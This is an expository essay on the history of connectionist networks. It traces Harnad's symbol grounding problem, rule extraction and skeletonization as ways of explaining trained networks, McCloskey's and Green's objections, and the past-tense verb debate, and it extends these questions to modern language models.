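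One can apply this precaution to the hidden unit that Hinton labelled "generation" in his family-tree network. If one replaced the 24 names and 12 relationships with meaningless strings, so that a fact might read "qov dax lim", the network would train exactly as before.

An analyst who didn't know the strings were about families could still look for a way to number the people so that each relationship always adds the same amount. Apart from the choice of starting points, direction and step size, only one useful numbering exists. Four relationships (father, mother, uncle and aunt) move one step in one direction, four (son, daughter, nephew and niece) move one step back, and the other four make no change. The facts about uncles rule out any alternative, because one of Colin's uncles is his mother's brother and the other is married to his father's sister. The three activity levels of Hinton's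 unit follow this numbering.

The analyst therefore didn't invent the three levels, but can't tell from the strings alone which end of the scale is older. An analyst who knew about families might guess what the strings meant, as a cryptologist would, but only by using knowledge that the network lacks. Harnad's warning applies to the label, not the division, as it did with the unit for nationality.

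Harnad (1993) later went further in *Symbol Grounding is an Empirical Problem*, arguing that when a network's inputs are themselves symbols, its internal states merely correlate with more symbols. He added that it is "a mistake to assign semantics to a feature-detector", even in a grounded system. By this standard, a unit that reliably responded to photographs of old people still wouldn't mean "old", because meaning would also require the rest of the system.

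### Horses, stripes and zebras

Harnad's proposed solution starts from two human abilities. People can discriminate, which means judging whether two things differ and by how much, and they can identify, which means giving a thing the right name. He proposed three kinds of representation to explain these abilities and build language on them:

- Iconic representations are analog copies of what objects project onto the senses, such as the shapes that horses cast on the retina. Comparing two of them is enough for discrimination.
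- Categorical representations keep only the features that reliably separate members of a category from things that someone might confuse with them. They make identification possible.
- Symbolic representations are strings of category names that describe further categories.

Icons alone aren't enough for identification because there are too many of them and they blend into one another. Harnad proposes using networks to find the features that matter. A network would receive icons with feedback about their names and adjust its weights until it could name new examples correctly. Its output "horse" would still not be the statement "this is a horse", because the network has nothing that corresponds to "this" or "is".

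The system can make statements by combining names. Someone who has learned to recognise horses and stripes by sight but has never seen a zebra could identify one at the first encounter from the string "zebra" = "horse" & "stripes". The new word inherits its grounding from the two old ones. Harnad illustrated the dictionary problem with the Chinese entry for "zebra", which is "striped horse". The entry is useless to someone who knows only the dictionary and cannot already recognise horses and stripes.

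Harnad argued that some words must be elementary symbols with a direct sensory basis, but he didn't insist that "horse" is one of them. He proposed testing whether the complete system meets the eight criteria and whether it can discriminate, identify and describe everything its symbols refer to. He acknowledged that a system could pass both tests and still lack subjective meaning.

### Networks that sort lines

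The hybrid needs a mechanism that can learn categories from sensory input. In *Categorical Perception and the Evolution of Supervised Learning in Neural Nets*, Harnad, Hanson and Lubin (1991) studied how networks do this in a very simple case. They were interested in categorical perception, which occurs with colours as well as speech sounds. Two wavelengths on either side of the line between yellow and green look more different than two wavelengths the same distance apart that both look yellow.

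The networks received eight "lines" of different lengths, in one of six codes. In the simplest place code, line 4 is 00010000, so any two lines are equally different. In the simplest thermometer code, line 4 is 11110000, so lines of similar length have similar patterns, as real lines would on the retina. The researchers called this code more iconic. The other four codes spread some activity to neighbouring units or suppressed it near the edges.

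Training had two stages. In the first, the network learned to reproduce its input, and the researchers measured the distance between the hidden patterns for every pair of lines. In the second, they added an output unit for the category name, continued training until the network could also give lines 1 to 4 one name and lines 5 to 8 another, and measured the distances again. For each code, they trained 50 networks in the first stage and used each one to train ten in the second.

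Categorical perception appeared with all six codes. Lines in the same category moved closer together, lines in different categories moved apart, or both. The researchers then tested several possible causes:

| Possible cause | Test | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The hidden layer is too narrow | Use up to 12 hidden units for the eight inputs | The effect remained |
| Training continues for too long | Stop as soon as the network separates the categories | The effect was smaller but present |
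| The same network does both tasks | Compare separate networks | The effect was much weaker, and absent for some codes |

They attributed the effect to how such networks learn. The first stage pushes the hidden patterns apart, often into the corners of the space of possible activities. To name the categories, the network must then separate them with a flat boundary, which forces some patterns back towards others. The learning rule also pushes hardest on patterns near the boundary.

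Some separation is unavoidable, because the naming unit gets the category from the hidden layer. The researchers found more separation than the task seemed to require. But Anderson and colleagues had already simulated categorical perception in 1977 with a different kind of network. Damper and Harnad later showed that various neural mechanisms can produce it, and concluded that it may emerge in any sufficiently powerful general learning system. The effect is therefore compatible with Harnad's hybrid, but weak evidence that the mind works that way.

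A follow-up better supports his emphasis on icons. Harnad, Hanson and Lubin (1995), in *Learned Categorical Perception in Neural Nets*, used 12 lines, three categories and three hidden units. In one test, they taught networks the names of only the lines at the ends of each category (1, 4, 5, 8, 9 and 12). A network whose thermometer code spread activity to neighbouring units also categorised the other six lines correctly, but one with the simplest place code did not.

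The back-propagation rule explains the failure. A weight changes only when the unit sending activity through it is on. In the simple place code, line 2 has its own input unit, which is off whenever the network makes a naming error on another line, so those errors never adjust the weights from that unit. With the thermometer code, line 2 shares input units with lines that the network has learned to name.

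These networks were not grounded by Harnad's own standard, though. Their "lines" were numbers that the researchers supplied, and 11110000 could just as well stand for a temperature. He acknowledged in 1993 that the networks he tested were "isolated toy nets", whereas his full model would receive sensory projections. In *A connectionist model for categorical perception and symbol grounding*, Greco, Cangelosi and Harnad later trained networks to name geometric shapes.

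### Objections at the 1993 symposium

Harnad met several of his critics at a symposium called *Grounding, Situatedness, and Meaning*. Christiansen and Chater (1993), in *Symbol Grounding*, argued that his problem was not new, since philosophers had long asked how a mental state can refer to something. They thought networks were no more grounded than symbolic programs. A network's hidden patterns reflect the structure of its inputs, but programmers prepare those inputs, and anyone can reinterpret them.

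Harnad agreed about networks on their own, but he said the problem was that a symbol system's interpretation comes from someone outside it, not that the system can be reinterpreted. The interpretation would still come from outside even if only one were possible. A grounded robot would still use its symbol for "cat" to pick out cats, whatever anyone took the symbol to mean.

Errors present a harder problem. Suppose a state means whatever it correlates with, and a person-detector sometimes responds to shadows at night. Its state then seems to mean "person or pattern of shadows", so the response to shadows is correct. Christiansen and Chater considered two solutions. The first is that training fixes the meaning, but a finite set of examples always fits many different concepts. The second is to count only responses in good conditions, but one must already know the meaning to decide which conditions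 are good. Night, for example, is a bad time to detect people but a good time to detect people-or-shadows.

Harnad replied with a story about people who live on mushrooms, some edible and some poisonous. A forager who eats a poisonous mushroom gets sick, and one who avoids the edible ones goes hungry. These consequences show that the forager has made a mistake, and they train the networks in the forager's head. Harnad's standard of error therefore lies outside the network, and correlation alone doesn't provide such a standard.

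But consequences don't settle exactly what a word refers to. If every mushroom that makes the foragers sick also contains a certain chemical, they would learn the same lessons whether "toadstool" meant "mushroom that makes us sick" or "mushroom with that chemical". Harnad set this question aside because he wanted to explain only how people sort and name things. Christiansen and Chater had argued that nobody can set it aside, since calling a network's states "representations" already assumes some theory of meaning.

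Christiansen and Chater also asked how a system could ground words for things that don't exist. Harnad's favourite case was the "peekaboo unicorn", a horned horse that vanishes when anyone tries to observe it. He thought the phrase was grounded as long as its parts were. Christiansen and Chater objected that this requires definitions, and that most psychologists of concepts thought ordinary words have none. People also treat membership in many categories as a matter of degree. The zebra example is open to this objection, because a horse with painted stripes fits the definition. Harnad mentioned the painted horse but left it to the reader "as an exercise".

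Harnad's most important concession was that grounding is not the same as meaning. He accepted that even a robot that behaved exactly like a person might have no intrinsic meanings, and that nobody could prove grounding was necessary or sufficient for them. He was only betting that a robot with all our abilities would have a mind.

Touretzky (1993) argued in *The Hearts of Symbols* that grounding was irrelevant to the study of symbols. He said that people usually use the word "heart" metaphorically, as in "the heart of the argument", and that a visual detector for hearts wouldn't explain how they do that. He wanted researchers to concentrate on building and manipulating symbols and leave grounding to philosophers. Harnad answered that metaphorical uses depend on literal ones. He accepted that meanings assigned by observers are good enough for useful machines, but he didn't think they were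 good enough for a theory of thinking.

### Whether language models are grounded

A language model trained only on text faces something like Harnad's second dictionary task. In 1990 he cited absurd errors, such as the one about the phone, as symptoms of ungrounded symbols. Current models answer such questions easily, so his case against them depends much more on the argument from principle. In *Language Writ Large*, Harnad (2024) admitted that ChatGPT's abilities surprised him. He denied that it understands and said that no one knows how it performs so well. He suggested that it benefits from regularities in language that appear only at very large scale, and that effects like categorical perception in networks may also contribute to its performance.

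Others reached firmer conclusions. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) summarises an argument by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller that models can't learn meaning from the form of language alone. *Understanding AI* (2024) argues that language models already understand language in an elementary sense, partly because large bodies of text mirror the world.

The philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière make a more detailed case in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) lists the kinds of grounding they distinguish, which are referential, sensorimotor, relational, communicative and epistemic. They consider referential grounding, the link between a representation and what it represents, to be the most fundamental. It has two requirements:

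1. The state must carry information about something in the world, even through a long chain of causes.
2. Evolution, learning or training must have selected the state because carrying that information helped the system.

Text can meet the first requirement because people who live in the world wrote it. Fine-tuning for factual accuracy can meet the second because it preserves internal states that help the model give true answers. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that predicting text alone may sometimes be enough, as when a model trained on the moves of a board game develops states that track the board. They don't claim that a model with such states understands language or has a mind.

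They also conclude that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding. Attaching a language model to a robot doesn't ground the model's internal states if a separate system controls the robot's movements. But the training of newer robot models connects images, language and actions, so it can select internal states that help the robot act successfully.

In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) argue that language models avoid the grounding problem without solving it. The models depend on text that people have already grounded through experience, and they can only reduce that grounding, by making things up. Harnad called this "cheating" in *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, a reply posted in December 2025. People also learn most words from other words, but only after learning some categories directly, by trial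 and error. Harnad estimated that the smallest set of words from which someone could learn all the others through definitions may contain as few as 1,000, but a language model has not learned even that many directly.

Harnad added that a source of definitions doesn't have to be grounded itself. Someone who knows what horses and stripes are can learn the word "zebra" from a dictionary or a language model.

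Harnad disagrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière about whether a chain that always runs through other people's words can connect a representation to the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that people learn about quarks and ancient cities through testimony and books. Harnad would reply that those people already had other words that were connected to the world directly.

Experiments on language models don't settle this disagreement. In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) traced how models use information about the environment to predict words. They found that this happens mainly in the middle layers, where the attention mechanism gathers the relevant information. This shows where a model links words to information about the environment, but Harnad also requires the ability to act on the things the words refer to.

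Even if language models have grounded states, an analyst may give them the wrong labels. Coelho Mollo and Millière warn that models learn so differently from people that their states may stand for things that match no human concept.

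## The complaint that trained networks explain nothing

Around 1990, critics who complained that trained networks explain nothing meant two different things, both separate from Harnad's question about where a network's meanings come from. One complaint was that a diagnostic network gave its users an answer without a reason. The other was that psychologists had a network that read words aloud much as people do, but still didn't know how people do it. A remedy for one problem may not help with the other, because a doctor needs the reasons behind a particular answer, whereas a psychologist needs to know which features of the network produce the human-like behaviour and whether people share them.

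### Answers without reasons

Rule-based expert systems set the standard for giving reasons. MYCIN, a medical program written at Stanford in the 1970s, asked doctors questions about a patient, and a doctor who typed WHY could see the rule that had prompted the question. MYCIN could display the rule because it was using that rule to reason, and doctors could understand the rule because people had written it.

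A trained network has no such rules to display. Minsky (1990), in *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy*, called this opacity and considered it the most serious limitation of networks. He wrote that the knowledge in a network's coefficients "is not accessible outside that net".

Minsky (1988), in *ONR Final Report 1988*, written for the Office of Naval Research, traced the opacity of neural networks to addition. A sum doesn't reveal the numbers that went into it. If a unit's total input is 2, it may have received 1 + 1 or 7 − 5, and the units it feeds respond the same way to both. The problem is therefore worse in highly distributed networks, where each unit receives more connections.

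Minsky worried less about human users than about the other parts of a mind. In his theory, a mind is a society of specialised agencies that exploit and supervise one another. If one of them is an opaque network, an agency supervising it can only treat it as a "black box", and can't tell which part deserves credit for a success or reuse that part elsewhere. Minsky and Papert had raised a related problem in the epilogue they added to *Perceptrons* in 1988. The more closely the parts of a system interact, the fewer different things it can do at once, because two patterns in the same units interfere unless they happen to fit together. Touretzky and Hinton's production system had a limitation of this kind, since it could apply only one rule at a time.

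Minsky concluded that an opaque network would eventually stop learning unless it could turn some of its knowledge into clear representations of new concepts. He gave no figure for this limit, and allowed that it might be too high to matter. Language models with billions of weights have since gone far beyond the networks he knew, although people still can't readily interpret their weights. So opacity has limited learning less than he feared.

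He did not think symbols were always clearer. In one standard logical form, "at least two of A, B, C and D are true" becomes a list of six pairs: A and B, or A and C, and so on. The list obscures the simple idea. For "at least five of ten", it would have 252 entries. A single unit with ten weights of 1 and a threshold of 4.5 computes the same function, and its weights are much easier to understand than the formula.

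### Extracting rules

In *Connectionist Expert Systems* (1988), Stephen Gallant showed how a program could justify a network's answers with rules. His units take the value +1 for true, −1 for false and 0 for unknown. Here is a made-up unit for "infection", which turns on if its total input is positive:

| Finding | Weight |
| --- | --- |
| Fever | 5 |
| Rash | 3 |
| Cough | 2 |
| Headache | −1 |

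For a patient with all four findings, the total is 5 + 3 + 2 − 1 = 9, so the unit turns on. To explain this, the program takes the findings that favoured the answer, starting with the largest weight, and adds them to a rule until the remaining findings could not reverse the answer. Fever contributes 5, but the other three findings could contribute as little as −6, so fever isn't enough. Fever and rash contribute 8, and the other two could subtract at most 3, so the program reports that the patient has an infection because of the fever and the rash. The program uses the same arithmetic to decide when to stop asking questions. Once it knows about the fever and the rash, it doesn't need to ask about the cough or the headache.

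Repeating this for every possible patient gives four rules for the unit:

- fever and rash
- fever and cough
- fever and no headache
- rash, cough and no headache

The unit therefore turns on for a fever with any one of the other three signs, or for all three without a fever. Rash has three times the weight of headache, but the presence of one and the absence of the other have the same effect on whether the unit turns on. An analyst who ranked the findings by weight would miss this equivalence.

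These rules differ from MYCIN's because the network only adds up weights and never uses them. But each rule guarantees that the unit will turn on whenever its conditions hold, and a doctor can check whether that makes medical sense.

Gallant's method depends on the units having names. In his example, the units between symptoms and treatments stand for invented diseases, so every rule is readable. Hidden units trained by back-propagation have no names, and a doctor would learn nothing from "infection, because hidden units 3 and 7 are on". Their activities are also graded, so they don't fit Gallant's three values.

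Kazumi Saito and Ryohei Nakano avoided this problem in a network for medical diagnosis, also in 1988. They changed the symptoms at the input and observed the effect on the diagnoses, so their rules linked symptoms directly to diseases. The drawback is the number of possible rules. A rule can require a symptom to be present, require it to be absent or ignore it, so four symptoms give 3⁴ = 81 combinations and 20 give about 3.5 billion. A practical search has to skip most of them, so it may miss conditions that produce a diagnosis.

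### Trimming a network

In *Skeletonization*, Mozer and Smolensky tried to make the network itself simpler. They remarked that anyone who opens up a network, like anyone who opens up a brain, sees only "a big pile of goo". Cluster analysis had helped, but they wanted to know what individual units contributed. They thought someone trying to understand a network might prefer a simple one that is right in 95% of cases to a complicated one that is always right. Their method measures how important each unit is and removes the least important ones.

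Mozer and Smolensky gave several reasons why a unit with large outgoing weights might not be important. The effects of its connections may cancel out. The units it feeds may be so close to their limits that more input makes no difference, or they may have little influence themselves. Or the unit may have nearly the same activity for every input, in which case a bias could replace it.

They defined the relevance of unit i as the amount by which the error rises when the unit is removed:

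ρ_i = E(without unit i) − E(with unit i)

Calculating this exactly takes a separate pass through the training set for each unit. With 100 units and 1,000 training patterns, that is 100,000 presentations. To save time, Mozer and Smolensky imagined a dial, α_i, that multiplies the unit's activity. At 1 the unit works normally, and at 0 it has no effect. They estimated the result of turning the dial to 0 from the slope of the error at 1:

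ρ_i ≈ −∂E/∂α_i

For a single input pattern, this equals y_i Σ_k δ_k w_ki, the unit's activity multiplied by the error signal propagated back to it from the next layer. One backward pass per pattern therefore gives estimates for every unit.

The estimate can be far too small. Suppose an output unit should be on and has a bias of −5, and one fully active hidden unit feeds it through a weight of 10. The output is 0.993 with the hidden unit and 0.007 without it, so the hidden unit's true relevance, measured by absolute error, is 0.987. The slope gives an estimate of only 0.066, because the logistic curve is almost flat there. With squared error, the estimate falls to 0.0009, because the slope also shrinks with the remaining error. For this reason, Mozer and Smolensky used absolute error to measure relevance, although they trained with squared error. They also smoothed the fluctuating estimates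 over time and used them only to rank the units.

Their simplest example has four inputs, one hidden unit, one output and ten training patterns. Input A always matches the correct answer, so the network needs nothing else. The table shows averages over 100 runs:

| | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation with the correct answer | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Weight to the hidden unit | 3.15 | 1.23 | 0.83 | −0.01 |
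| Estimated relevance | 0.46 | −0.03 | 0.01 | −0.02 |

Each input is either −1 or 1, and A's weight is larger than the other three combined. With these average weights and no bias, A alone determines whether the hidden unit's input is positive or negative, even though the weights make B seem more than a third as important as A. The estimates correctly single out A, but its exact relevance was 5.36, about 12 times the estimate.

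The measure also works on hidden units. In another task, the output should be on if inputs A and B are both on. As an exception, it should also be on if all four inputs are off. Training produced one hidden unit for the rule and one for the exception, with average relevances of 1.49 and 0.17. Removing the exception unit leaves a network that computes exactly "A and B", which is correct for 15 of the 16 inputs. With squared error, the estimates were 0.029 for the rule unit and 0.033 for the exception unit, so the researchers would have removed the rule unit instead.

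In a third task, the network had to tell eastbound trains from westbound ones using seven features. Either of two simple rules, each using only two features, was enough. The trained network used nearly all seven, because six were partly correlated with the answer. Mozer and Smolensky trimmed the inputs to two, and in all 100 runs the remaining pair matched one of the simple rules. Random trimming would leave such a pair only 2 times in 21.

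However, skeletonization retrains the network after each removal, so the final rule describes the trimmed network, while the original relied on nearly every feature. The method is therefore a good way to find a simple rule that solves a task, but it gives weaker evidence of how the original network solved it.

Measuring one unit at a time can also mislead when units duplicate each other. If the output unit above had two duplicate hidden units, each connected to it by a weight of 10, removing either would barely change the output, but removing both would turn it off. An analyst who looked only at the individual scores would conclude that neither mattered. Mozer and Smolensky recalculated relevance after each removal, so the second unit's score would rise once the first was gone.

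### Whether a working network is a theory

The psychologist Michael McCloskey made the scientific complaint in *Networks and Theories* (1991), arguing that connectionist networks are neither theories nor simulations of theories, although they may help researchers develop theories. His main example was Mark Seidenberg and James McClelland's 1989 network for reading words aloud, which reproduced many findings about human readers.

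The strongest form of the argument applies even to a network that works perfectly. Suppose a psychologist produces a sealed box that correctly predicts how long people take to read any word. The box would be useful, but nobody would call it a theory of reading, because it wouldn't explain its predictions. Opening it wouldn't help if it contained thousands of weights that nobody could interpret. Saying that "knowledge of words is distributed over the connections" wouldn't help much either, because this is true of countless networks, including many that read nothing like people.

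Psychologists had good reason to value earlier computer simulations. In *Connectionist Modelling and Cognitive Psychology*, Coltheart calls the two benefits of a successful simulation sufficiency and completeness. If a program based on a theory behaves as people do, the theory is sufficient to produce the behaviour. Writing the program also forces the theorist to make the theory complete by filling any gaps. Training a network fills the gaps automatically, so the theorist may never learn what filled them.

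Green's *Are Connectionist Models Theories of Cognition?* later applied a similar complaint to single units. He argued that each unobservable entity in a good theory has a specific role. Mendel could not see genes, but each gene in his theory accounted for a particular trait. Likewise, a symbolic model of grammar would produce ungrammatical phrases without its rule for attaching nouns. A network, however, would probably work just as well without its "unit 123". A successful network with 326 units also does not show that the mind uses 326 of anything, since 325 or 327 units might have worked equally well.

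Green imagined a historian who trains a network to simulate political revolutions. The inputs describe the economy, public morale and popular ideas, and the outputs are possible results, such as a revolution or a suppressed uprising. Between them are 72 units that the historian calls "a distributed representation of the socio-political situation of the time". Green thought that even if the simulation worked beautifully, it would teach us very little about revolutions unless someone could interpret what happens inside the network.

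Mozer and Smolensky's results partly support Green. To their surprise, they could often remove a hidden unit without retraining and still get the required performance. But they could also justify the exception unit in just the way Green demanded, because the network gets one particular input wrong without it. Whether a unit has a specific job therefore depends on the network, and an analyst can test this by removing the unit.

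The one way out Green saw was to treat the units as neurons and the network as a literal model of the brain. But he noted that a typical unit excites some units and inhibits others, which few neurons in mammals do. *Connectionism Reconsidered* adds that likeness to the brain can't justify models trained with back-propagation, which even Hinton had considered biologically implausible. Green also considered a comparison with early atomic theory, which explained visible matter by vast numbers of unseen atoms. He replied that atoms are just small pieces of matter that people could see if they looked closely enough, whereas nobody knows where in a mind to look for a connectionist unit.

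He suspected that networks succeed partly because they have so many adjustable numbers. This objection is weaker when training and testing use different kinds of data. Seidenberg and McClelland trained their network on correct pronunciations, not human reading times, so its match with those times didn't come from fitting the weights to them. But they also chose the coding, the size of the network and the training words, and these choices could have affected the match.

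### Explaining networks by how they learn

Stephen Hanson and David Burr had offered one answer a year before McCloskey's paper, in *What Connectionist Models Learn* (1990). They thought the distinctive strength of connectionism was that it let researchers study systematically how learning and representation affect each other, rather than its use of distributed representation or its resemblance to the brain. On this view, the task and the learning rule would partly explain a pattern in the hidden units. In his follow-up to NETtalk, for example, Rosenberg explained much of the network's arrangement of vowels by counting which letters spell them.

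The journal published commentaries with the article. Van Gelder's was titled "Connectionist models learn what?", and others called for a deeper analysis of learning and for network theorists to expose their hidden assumptions. An appeal to learning needs more detail to count as an explanation, because the hidden units of any successfully trained network developed as they did because this reduced the error. Rosenberg's account is more informative, since the spelling counts might not have matched the arrangement of the vowels.

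Seidenberg answered McCloskey in *Connectionist Models and Cognitive Theory* (1993) by distinguishing two uses of networks. A researcher can use one to implement an existing theory, as a kind of statistical tool for analysing complex data. Alternatively, connectionism can supply a small set of general principles that apply in many domains. He connected this with the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between descriptive theories, which summarise the findings in one area, and explanatory theories, which derive those findings from principles not introduced just to fit them.

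People read words with exceptional pronunciations, such as "pint", more slowly than regular words, but the difference is large only for rare words. A descriptive theory could state this pattern as a fact. A connectionist can derive it from two general assumptions: that different influences on a unit add up, and that its activity levels off as its input grows. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a frequent word contributes 3 to a unit's input and a rare one contributes 1. Words with similar spellings add 1 if they follow the same pronunciation pattern and subtract 1 if they conflict with it. The total input is then 4 for a frequent regular word and 2 for a frequent exception, compared with 2 and 0 for rare words. Because activity levels off at higher inputs, the difference in activity is larger for the rare words.

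| Word | Total input | Activity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frequent, regular | 3 + 1 = 4 | 0.98 |
| Frequent, exceptional | 3 − 1 = 2 | 0.88 |
| Rare, regular | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0.88 |
| Rare, exceptional | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0.50 |

An exceptional pronunciation lowers activity by 0.10 for a frequent word and by 0.38 for a rare one, so if lower activity means slower reading, it slows the reading of rare words much more. David Plaut and colleagues, including Seidenberg and McClelland, published a fuller version of this argument in 1996. The argument doesn't depend on what any hidden unit stands for, or on whether the network has 325 units or 326.

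Goldsmith (1998) used Seidenberg's distinction to answer Green, whose demands fit what Seidenberg called a descriptive theory. Green had anticipated this kind of defence. He argued that if connectionists claim only that some network with a certain general architecture and learning rule is involved, the claim is too safe to have much scientific value.

The 1989 version of the reading network was worse than people at pronouncing made-up words. Plaut and colleagues kept the general principles but changed how the network coded spellings and sounds, and the new networks did much better. A supporter could say that the principles survived the test, though a critic could object that much of the improvement came from the choice of code, which the principles didn't determine. Seidenberg's reply succeeds for effects that follow from the principles alone, such as the one in the table. For anything that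 depends on the details of a particular network, McCloskey's complaint stands until someone analyses that network.

### The complaints applied to language models

Both complaints still apply to the language models of 2025 and 2026, though the practical one has changed. Users can now ask a model for its reasons and get a fluent explanation. But the explanation is itself generated text, and even a plausible one may leave out what determined the answer. Gallant's rules were stilted, but the arithmetic guaranteed that their conditions were enough to produce the answer.

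The scientific complaint is most relevant to Hinton's claim that large language models are the best model we have of how people understand language. A language model can match human behaviour closely even if nobody knows which of its features people share. McCloskey suggested treating networks like laboratory animals, which researchers can study in ways they can't study people, even though the animals are not theories of human beings. This suits language models well, because researchers with access to a model's weights can record every unit's activity, disable any part and run the same sentence again.

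## Whether the structure lies in the network, its data or its reader

A researcher who can record from every unit in a network still has to work out where a regularity came from. The designers may have built it into the way they encoded the inputs, the training data may already have contained it, or the researcher may have read it into the results. The longest argument over this question was about the past tense of English verbs.

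### A network that learned past tenses

Young children tend to say "came" and "went" correctly at first. Later they also say "comed" and "goed", and they take several years to stop. Many linguists saw these errors as evidence that children learn a rule, since they probably didn't copy "goed" from an adult. In *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, Rumelhart and McClelland tried to produce the same stages with a network that contains no rules. They compared language to a honeycomb, whose regular cells result from the forces between balls of wax. A rule can describe the honeycomb, but the mechanism that produces it doesn't contain a statement of that rule.

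Their network has 460 input units for the verb's stem and 460 output units for its past tense. Every input connects to every output, and there are no hidden units. All 211,600 weights start at zero. When an output unit comes on by mistake, the program subtracts 1 from the weight of each connection it receives from an active input and adds 1 to its threshold. When the unit stays off by mistake, the program does the reverse.

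Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the network for ten rounds on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular. They then added 410 less common verbs, 334 of them regular, and continued for another 190 rounds. The network did well on the first ten verbs until the new ones were added. For about the next 20 rounds, it favoured regularised forms such as "comed" over the correct irregular ones. It then favoured the correct forms again, and by the end made almost no errors on the 420 verbs.

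A toy network in the same chapter shows why performance dips. It has eight inputs and eight outputs. Each input pattern turns on one unit from 1 to 3, one from 4 to 6, and either 7 or 8. The rule is to copy the first two and swap 7 with 8, so (2, 5, 8) becomes (2, 5, 7). Of the 18 possible patterns, only (1, 4, 7) is an exception, and it stays the same. The network first trained on the exception and one regular pattern, 20 times each, and learned them as two unrelated facts. It then trained on all 18 patterns. Because 17 of them required the swap, after ten rounds the network was swapping the exception too. After 500 rounds it got nearly everything right.

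The exception has no connection of its own in this network; the same weights handle it and the regular patterns around it. For instance, output 7 will be correct in all 18 cases if its weights are +1 from inputs 1 and 4, −1 from inputs 2, 3, 5, 6 and 7, and +4 from input 8. For (1, 4, 7) the total is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the unit comes on. For (1, 5, 7) it is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, so the unit stays off. An analyst would therefore find neither a stored rule nor a separate list of exceptions in the weights.

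### What the input code contributed

A word is a sequence of sounds, but the network's input is a set of active units, which has no order. To represent the order, Rumelhart and McClelland borrowed the psychologist Wayne Wickelgren's idea of describing a word by its overlapping triples of sounds. If # marks the edge of a word, "came" consists of #-k-a, k-a-m and a-m-#. With 35 sounds there are 42,875 triples, not counting those at the edges of words. Giving each triple its own unit would have required about two billion connections.

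They therefore broke the sounds into phonetic features. Each sound has one value on each of four dimensions, such as place of articulation and voicing. The dimensions have three, two, three and two values, which makes ten possible features in all. An input unit stands for a feature of a sound, a feature of the sound before it and a feature of the sound after it. They kept only the combinations in which the two neighbours' features belong to the same dimension, which leaves 9 + 4 + 9 + 4 = 26 pairs. Each pair can combine with any of the ten features of the middle sound, so there are 26 × 10 = 260 units. Another 200 units describe the beginnings and ends of words.

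They also "blurred" the code. Whenever a unit came on, so did most of the units that matched it on the middle sound and only one of the two neighbouring sounds. This made the patterns for different verbs more alike, so learning about one verb affected others.

Two critiques appeared in the journal *Cognition* in 1988. Joel Lachter and Thomas Bever argued that the network succeeded because its input code already contained the distinctions that linguistic rules use. Pinker and Prince, in *On Language and Connectionism*, likewise argued that coding the data was the crucial step, because no learning procedure can find a pattern that the code leaves out.

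The regular past tense shows what they meant. English adds /t/ after a voiceless sound, as in "walked", /d/ after a voiced one, as in "jogged", and an extra syllable after a final /t/ or /d/, as in "patted". Ten of the 460 input units mark a voiceless sound at the end of a word (or a short vowel, which shares the same value), and "walk" turns on four of them. Because the input already marked voicing, the network only had to learn that those units predict /t/.

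Pinker and Prince borrowed an example from the linguist Morris Halle. English speakers who pronounce "Bach" with its German final sound know that the past tense of a verb "to Bach" would end in /t/, although no English word contains the German sound. A network can make this generalisation if its code marks the sound as voiceless. If it had one unit per triple of sounds, the unit for the triple that ends "Bach" would have no trained connections.

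The blurring helped too. For a triple A-B-C, the program also turned on units for X-B-C and A-B-Z, but never for triples with a different middle sound. Lachter and Bever showed that this partly restores the single sound as a unit of description. Pinker and Prince objected that nothing in connectionist theory required the blurring, which they called "an external imposition".

But they also thought the code was poor. "Slit" and "silt" sound alike but have no triples in common. In the Australian language Oykangand, "albal" means straight and "albalbal" means ramrod straight, yet the two words have the same set of triples. The network could also learn to reverse words, turning "pit" into "tip", as easily as it could learn to copy them, though no human language forms words by reversing them. The designers had therefore not simply given the network a linguist's analysis, since their code made voicing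 easy to use but the order of sounds hard to use.

A fairer version of the charge is that nobody knew which components mattered. Pinker and Prince complained that Rumelhart and McClelland had judged the model only by its overall resemblance to children, with "no apportioning of credit or blame" among its parts. Apportioning credit requires changing one part and training the model again.

*Implementations are not conceptualizations* (MacWhinney and Leinbach, 1991) responded to both critiques with a new version of the verb network. Later networks had some success in meeting the objections to the sound code and the training schedule. Rumelhart and McClelland had claimed only that their code was good enough for the 500 most frequent verbs, and that its general principles, such as coarse coding, were important. A successful network with a different code supports them on this point because it shows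 that the original 460 features weren't essential, though it doesn't show that a network could work without any phonetic features.

### The schedule and the scoring

The timing of the dip came from the training schedule. In the first ten rounds 20% of the verbs were regular. From the eleventh round 80% were, and the network began to regularise at exactly that point. Rumelhart and McClelland admitted that their schedule exaggerated the change, but defended it by arguing that children's vocabularies grow explosively at some stage. Pinker and Prince rejected this as an explanation of the stages in children. The simulation shows that a sudden influx of regular verbs is enough to cause the dip in a network, but not whether children experience such an influx.

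The researchers also helped to turn the network's output into words. The active output units almost never matched a word exactly. To score "give", the researchers compared four candidates: "gave", "give", "gived" and "gaved". Each candidate got credit for the active features it explained, and candidates that explained the same feature split the credit for it. As Pinker and Prince pointed out, this is a forced choice, so it doesn't show what the network would have produced on its own. The measured preference for "gived" over "gave" is real, but people who knew English chose the candidates, so Harnad's hall of mirrors is a danger here.

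An analyst could have read the weights correctly and still mislabeled what the network learned. The choice between /t/, /d/ and an extra syllable also occurs outside the past tense, in adjectives made from nouns, such as "hooked", "long-nosed" and "one-handed". Plurals follow a parallel pattern with /s/ and /z/. The same restriction on voicing applies within simple words. English has words like "act", which end in two voiceless consonants, but none that end in /k/ followed by /d/. Pinker and Prince argued that a linguist can state the restriction once for the whole language, whereas a separate network for each ending would have to learn it again each time. An analyst who found the restriction in this network and called it part of the past-tense rule would be describing the training set, which contained only past tenses.

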